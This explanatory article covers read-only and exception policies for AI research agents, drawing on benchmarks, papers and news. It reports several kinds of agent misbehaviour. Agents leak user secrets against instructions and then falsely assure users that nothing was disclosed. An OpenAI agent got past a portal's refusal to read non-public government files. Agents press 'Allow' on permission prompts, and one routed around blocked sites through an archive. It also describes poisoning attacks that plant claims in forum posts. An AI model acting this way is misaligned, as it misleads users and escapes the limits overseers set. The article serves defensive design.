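An agent can reveal private information even without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and later to register them for a community event. The event's website lets people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or on their own. If the agent picks the union, the website's log records the user's affiliation.

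*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, measured how often this happens. It has 20 scenarios with five tasks each, and each scenario is about one kind of secret, such as the user's occupation, subscription plan or bank. In each task, the agent first learns the secret while doing a job on one website. It then does a second job on another site, where a page offers one option for each possible secret and at least one general option that completes the job just as well. Every session includes an instruction not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details.

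Agents sometimes pick the matching option by chance, so the researchers also ran sessions that skipped the first job. They rotated the secrets and shuffled the order of the options. Their score is the difference between two rates:

leakage score = 100 × (rate of choosing the matching option with the secret − rate of choosing it without the secret)

A score of zero means that knowing the secret made no difference. Across 9,760 sessions, the six models' average scores ranged from 53.4 for Qwen3-VL to 65.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

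Agents that knew a secret chose the matching option in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the general option in 31.2%, compared with 87.2% when they had no secret. The instruction wasn't enough, even for agents that had noted it. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it revealed the secret in 56.7% of them. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the final answer assured the user that the agent had disclosed nothing. Users therefore can't rely on such assurances, and operators should check them against a log of what the agent opened.

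How much the agents leaked depended heavily on the kind of secret. Scores averaged 83.0 in scenarios about personal attributes, account settings and items linked to the user, but were below 3 for the user's bank and health provider. Agents may more readily recognise a disclosure when they name a bank than when they open a guide for Premium subscribers.

A read-only policy reduces this harm because it would block the event registration and other tasks in which the agent imports records from an account. It would still let the agent open a guide to one subscription plan or a collection of resources for doctors. Opening these pages could reveal the user's subscription plan or occupation, which were among the secrets that leaked most. Checking that an address is public would not prevent this either, because every visitor sees the same links.

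Read-only browsing also needs a limit on what the agent remembers from one task to the next. In the 13 scenarios that allowed a comparison, the average score was 70.7 when the first task required the secret and 32.0 when it didn't. Agents wrote the secret in their notes in 93.3% of sessions in the first case and 25.5% in the second. Once they had noted it, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in both cases. Shahriar and colleagues recommend keeping only what the next task needs, since erasing everything could break tasks that depend on earlier ones. For unrelated research questions, an operator can start a new agent each time.

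The websites were simple and synthetic, and the agents kept their full history, so the rates may differ on real sites or with software that summarises earlier steps. The operator of a real site also learns less if they cannot connect the choice to a particular person.

### Why an agent with no private data has less to leak

OpenAI analyses these attacks in terms of a source and a sink. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the agent, such as text on a web page. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. A read-only policy removes several sinks, but a research agent always has a source and a sink because it has to read strangers' pages and follow links.

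The operator can remove the agent's access to private data. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which a user asked for deep research on the day's emails. One email contained instructions to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the test runs. An agent without access to the mailbox would have had no employee record to send.

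A logged-out browser profile keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, but the agent can still leak private facts it has been given. Every AgentTell session started in a fresh profile without cookies, and the agents still leaked secrets they had read earlier in the same session. The operator therefore also has to keep private facts out of the task and any attached files.

The household could ask for the subsidy rates for every income bracket and then find its own row, without telling the agent its income. But some questions are themselves revealing. A search for the treatment of a rare disease, for example, suggests that somebody is ill. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the website also receives that computer's network address.

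### False claims in ordinary pages

A web page can still mislead an agent that has no access to private data. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attacker who adds a short recommendation to a page that research agents often read, such as a Reddit thread. The recommendation can be a false opinion with no command in it, so the attack succeeds if the agent treats it as evidence.

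The researchers gave three open research systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses the systems retrieved belonged to sites where the public can post, and the same pages kept coming up. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

For each topic, the researchers then invented something to promote. They added roughly 13 words about it to the search-result snippet of the page that was retrieved most often among those that accept public posts. They changed the data on its way to the agent, so they put nothing false on the live web.

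| Result | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the planted text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invented item, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, out of runs the text reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's headline success rate of 38% to 51% corresponds to the last row. Across all runs, the attack succeeded about a fifth to just over a third of the time. In one example, 12 words on a Reddit page led a system to report that a nonexistent restaurant was "highly recommended".

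Planted text still influenced the agents when it was a small part of a longer page. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with the text at the end, it made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but they still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs the text reached. The effect also varied by topic. STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service every time the text reached it, but never an invented cryptocurrency.

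After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a forum about medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks there. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of its reports, the agent mentioned a compound that does not exist.

The results can't be applied directly to current commercial products. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the study did not test how long planted comments would survive moderation. It also did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents, because that would have required posting falsehoods on the live web. Those products may differ considerably in how exposed they are. Public-posting sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's, although an agent can also use pages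 it doesn't cite.

A read-only policy does not reduce this harm, because it lets the agent read forum threads. It stops the agent from ordering the invented product, but a person may trust the report and try to buy it.

Blocking all public-posting sites would stop the attacks in the study. On Co-STORM, blocking them lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still count this as a loss, because the score does not fully measure what first-hand accounts contribute. The household, for example, would lose the thread in which owners report their running costs, which a manufacturer is unlikely to publish.

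Automatic detection did not work well. A filter that looks for unnatural text failed because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because the attack changed only a small part of each one. The researchers calculated that having a language model screen every public post would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but they did not measure how many planted claims it would catch.

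An operator could instead require the agent to confirm claims about a product or company on a site where the public cannot post before recommending it. The agent would also have to label anything in its report that rests only on user comments. The study did not test such a rule. It would probably catch an invented restaurant more often than a false claim about a real one.

### Files that were never meant to be public

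An agent can commit a breach just by reading non-public files. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened such files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body.

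BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal also blocked the agent's request at first, but the agent found a way around the restriction. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, and that the agent had accessed only public information, with authorisation, on three other government websites. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

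Besides reading files, the agent created a small test file on the server, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal. A ban on writing should have prevented the test file, but it would not by itself have protected the files the agent read. Blocking login pages would not have helped either, because the agent used no account or password.

The policy must therefore require the agent to accept a refusal. When a web server returns a standard error code denying access, software outside the model could block further requests to that site and tell the user what the agent could not access. This would block some permitted requests, since websites also turn agents away by accident. A public-address check would also help protect a private file that has its own address, as long as the crawler has not already found it.

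An unauthorised read can go unnoticed for months, whereas an unwanted order is usually noticed when it is delivered. OpenAI had recorded the breach of the Australian government health portal internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. An operator can detect unauthorised reads sooner by logging every request and having someone promptly review those that follow a refusal.

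Australia now plans to require faster reporting. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* describes 18 recommendations from a government review, including mandatory incident reports with fixed deadlines and a new offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The government accepted all 18 in November, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which also reports that the agent's access broke no existing Australian law. The police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

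## What research does the policy block, and how are exceptions granted?

A read-only agent cannot use sources that require it to log in, submit a form or operate controls on the page. Subscription newspapers and academic journals are the most obvious loss, because their text is behind a login. Some court and company registers also require an account, while others are open to anyone but can be searched only through a form with several fields. Insurers and installers often give a price only after a visitor has entered details about a person or a house. Interactive maps and calculators may show nothing useful until a visitor drags, ticks or types something.

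An operator can allow some of this research without granting an exception. Many calculators run entirely in the browser, so the operator could enable their controls and use a method filter to block any POST requests. This wouldn't work for an installer's quote form, because submitting it sends the installer an enquiry, and the installer may then phone the household.

### What Odysseys left out

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of web tasks from real browsing histories. They recruited 248 people in the US and UK, whose Chrome histories yielded 2,380 labelled "journeys", each a group of page visits with one purpose. A language model screened every journey for an accurate description, feasibility, login requirements and overall quality. The researchers then reviewed the journeys by hand, after which 696 (29.2%) remained.

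Jang and colleagues don't report how many journeys they lost to login alone, so the 71% can't be taken as the share of browsing that needs an account. Their criteria also overlap, since a journey counted as infeasible if it needed credentials or extra personal details. The model also judged 71.8% of the participants' journey labels inaccurate, although rewriting the labels could make some of those journeys usable.

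Agents carry out the finished benchmark's 200 tasks on the live internet. Jang and colleagues designed the tasks around browsing, searching and comparing, to avoid real side effects such as purchases and submitted forms. They tested eight models, so a task that ended in an order could have produced eight real orders.

Some tasks still involve more than reading. The rewritten instructions can include adding items to a cart so that progress is visible. One task, planning a tour of all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, requires an itinerary in CryptPad, an online document editor. The read-only policy would block both steps, although the agent could put the itinerary in its answer instead. Another task is to compare travel insurance for a Canadian living in Pittsburgh and open any useful quote pages, which may require details about the traveller.

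Because the filters removed tasks that need a login, an agent's score on Odysseys can't be used to measure how much a login ban limits the agent. Other benchmarks have the same gap. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that Online-Mind2Web marks all 300 of its tasks as needing no login, and that only two of the 4,322 instructions in AutoWeb-World, a synthetic benchmark, explicitly mention logging in.

### Microsoft's agent behind the login

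Microsoft instead let its research agent, Researcher with Computer Use, read subscription sites and operate interactive pages. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025) explains that the agent's browser ran in Microsoft's cloud, on a virtual machine that existed for only one session. A classifier checked every outgoing connection, including page visits, to determine whether the domain was safe, whether the request fitted the user's question and what type of content was involved. If a site required a login, the user took control of the browser through a screen-sharing connection. The agent could not use the user's work files unless the user allowed it.

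Microsoft says the agent did 44% better than the existing Researcher on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, and 6% better on GAIA, which tests assistants on questions that require searching and reasoning. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores. It's hard to tell how much logging in contributed to the gains, because the agent got a full browser and a terminal for running code at the same time. In one of Microsoft's two examples, the agent pieced together an answer from company filings and press releases. In the other, it downloaded a World Bank dataset and filtered it with Python. A read-only agent that could download files and run code could probably have answered both questions.

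The separate machine caused a problem for at least one customer, who commented under the announcement that company policy did not let external devices log in.

Microsoft retired the feature on 1 July 2026 and moved its browsing abilities to Copilot Cowork, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Computer Use moves from Researcher in Frontier to Copilot Cowork* (2026). Cowork works in a hidden tab of the user's own Edge browser and uses the accounts already signed in there, according to Microsoft's user guide. It returns control to the user for a CAPTCHA, an expired login or a verification code, and asks for approval before submitting personal data or making changes.

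This arrangement is convenient for filing expenses, but it lacks the protection of a fresh browser. Administrators must turn on browser use, and according to Microsoft's administrator guide, Cowork follows the site lists and view-only policies they already apply to Edge.

### Chrome's confirmations

Parker explains that Google's agent in Chrome needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those that handle banking or medical information, and before it signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. The model cannot read these passwords directly. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent tries to pause and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step.

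Chrome checks each site against a fixed list of sensitive sites, so a planted instruction cannot stop it from asking for permission, but a small bank may be missing from the list. Chrome is less reliable at recognising purchases, and Parker says Google is still working to catch unusual cases. The user can also follow each step in a work log and take over or stop the task.

The sign-in confirmation is the most useful one for a research agent. A newspaper subscriber could approve the login without typing a password or showing it to the model. But the approval also gives the agent access to the subscriber's account pages, and Chrome prompts the user again only before steps it classifies as sensitive.

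### Three ways to grant an exception

The user can perform the blocked step or approve it for the agent to perform, or an administrator can write a rule in advance allowing it. Some platforms already offer both forms of user involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents uses confirmation for a simple yes or no and returns control to the user when they need to change or add something.

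Having the user complete logins, CAPTCHAs and age gates is the safest choice. The user sees the real page, the agent never handles the password, and nobody makes a false claim to the site. But someone has to be present, so an agent that reaches a login wall at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning. The read-only rule must stay in force after the user hands back the browser, because the agent is then in a logged-in session.

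A person can approve a step with one click. This works well for steps that a short prompt can fully describe, such as submitting a postcode to the subsidy lookup, but people often approve requests out of habit.

An administrator can consider a rule without a half-finished task waiting on the decision, and the rule works when nobody is present. The main danger is that it will be too broad. Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot* describes settings that limit Copilot's browsing to domains an administrator has authorised for a group of users. Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs* adds exceptions by scheme, subdomain or port. These settings have no field for purpose or expiry date, so an entry for the newspaper's domain also covers its account pages and lasts until someone removes it. Copilot still asks the user to handle logins and final submissions.

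The agent should not grant its own exceptions. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how phone agents running on four models responded to the same calendar-related permission pop-up during different tasks. The agents pressed "Allow" in 6 of 41 trials when the task involved a music app, but in 43 of 56 when it involved the calendar. A research agent might accept a login or consent screen just as readily if the screen appears to lead to the article it needs.

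### How often do people approve out of habit?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the approved commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the test software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

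Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with its classifier. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. A research agent should produce far fewer prompts than a coding agent, so the figure for early in a session is more relevant. Even then, about five in six testers approved the command.

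A better approval prompt helps people judge an agent's proposed actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve such actions, using one of four displays. Half of the 960 decisions involved an action that violated the user's instructions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
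|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing more information accounted for most of the improvement. The further gain from the statement of consequences could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

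Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but quietly widen what users trust the agent to do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers every action can be less safe than sending them only some, because reviewers tire.

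An operator could ask for exceptions once, before the research begins, by showing the user which few sites need a login and why. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to.

### A rule for the newspaper's login wall

The household's agent had to skip a newspaper article that required a login. If someone in the household subscribes, an administrator could write an exception like this invented example.

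| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Site | The newspaper's main origin and its login origin, and no others |
| Page types | The login page, for the subscriber only; articles and the search box, for the agent |
| Purpose | The heat-pump question, identified by its task number |
| Login | The subscriber logs in while the software pauses the agent |
| Still refused | Account settings, subscription and payment pages, comments, newsletters and article sharing |
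| Time | Until the task ends or 60 minutes after login, whichever comes first |
| Afterwards | Log out and delete the browser profile |
| Log | The administrator's name and every page the agent opens while logged in |

The purpose is the hardest part to enforce, because software cannot reliably tell whether an article on gas prices is relevant to heat pumps. Tying the exception to a single task at least prevents the agent from using it for the next one, and the log lets someone check what the agent read. A newspaper may keep a reader logged in for weeks, so to enforce a time limit, the software has to delete the browser profile as well as stop the agent.

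The rule would fail if the newspaper sent the subscriber to Google to log in, because Google's login origin isn't listed. The administrator could add that origin for the login step alone. Before granting the exception, the administrator should also check whether the subscription's terms allow automated reading.

If the agent needs more time, the user should be able to extend the deadline without changing anything else. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-ons that give agents new skills, similarly lets a user allow an action once or for the whole session, and a session approval keeps the limits of the original rule.

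### What should happen after a refusal?

When the software refuses a step, it needs to tell the agent why so that the agent can look for another source. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each refusal comes with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the session.

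Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, is stricter and stops the whole run if an agent tries to leave its list of permitted sites. That makes sense for an agent that copies data between two known systems, but a research agent could lose an hour's reading if it reached one login page.

Agents can be resourceful when something blocks them. In one Odysseys task, the websites of two yoga studios refused access, and Claude Opus 4.6 opened copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The user had asked for the next three classes, but the archived timetable dated from June 2024. The automatic judge still gave the agent full marks in a test from 2026. The message should therefore say which alternatives the agent may use. For the newspaper, it could read:

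> This login page is blocked. You may use other sources, but do not try to reach this article through an archive or a new account. List it as unread in your answer. The user can request an exception.

The user also needs an explanation when a policy blocks the agent. If a data-protection policy stops Cowork from taking a step, Microsoft has it name the step, explain that the organisation's policy forbids it and suggest how the user could complete it by hand.

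For each refusal, the log should record the time, task, address, request method, page type and rule that applied. It should also record whether the agent or the page's own scripts sent the request, and what the agent did next, which shows whether it accepted the refusal. The classifier's probability is also worth recording, to check the classifier's accuracy later. The software should remove private details from addresses before storing them.

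### Testing a deployment

An operator needs test cases that the policy should refuse and others that it should allow. *ClawBench* (2026) is a good source of cases to refuse. It has 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including orders, bookings and applications, and each task specifies the final submission.

Letting an agent attempt these tasks could make the policy look better than it is, because an agent that gets lost never reaches the final button. A person or a script should bring the browser to the last page and try to submit, with a separate block to catch any submission the policy misses. If the policy stopped all 153 submissions, the operator could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 2% of similar ones. This estimate wouldn't apply to kinds of site that the test left out.

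To find research that the policy wrongly blocks, the operator can run the same agent on Odysseys tasks with and without the policy, counting blocked carts and shared documents as correct refusals. Both runs need the same step limit, because a difference in the limit could easily hide the effect of the policy. Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200.

The operator should also count the policy's refusals separately from blocks by websites, which would otherwise look like false denies. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed nine sites with 20 tasks from Online-Mind2Web because those sites blocked the researchers' network. Tasks that need an account have to come from elsewhere, such as WebHarbor, which includes logging in, or requests from the operator's own users.

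In Anthropic's tests, its full coding classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier's fast first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A research operator might prefer this stricter setting, because failing to open a page usually does less harm than placing an unwanted order.

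False denials add up over a long task, just as missed actions do. Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps per task on Odysseys, so a false-denial rate of 0.4% per step would give it about a 28% chance of at least one false denial in a task of that length, if the errors were independent.

If users can approve exceptions, the operator has to test how well they review requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the person reviewing an agent catches them. An operator could occasionally send a harmless fake request, such as one to log in to a shoe shop during the heat-pump research, and count how many users approve it. Users who approve these requests may need a break, retraining or fewer prompts.
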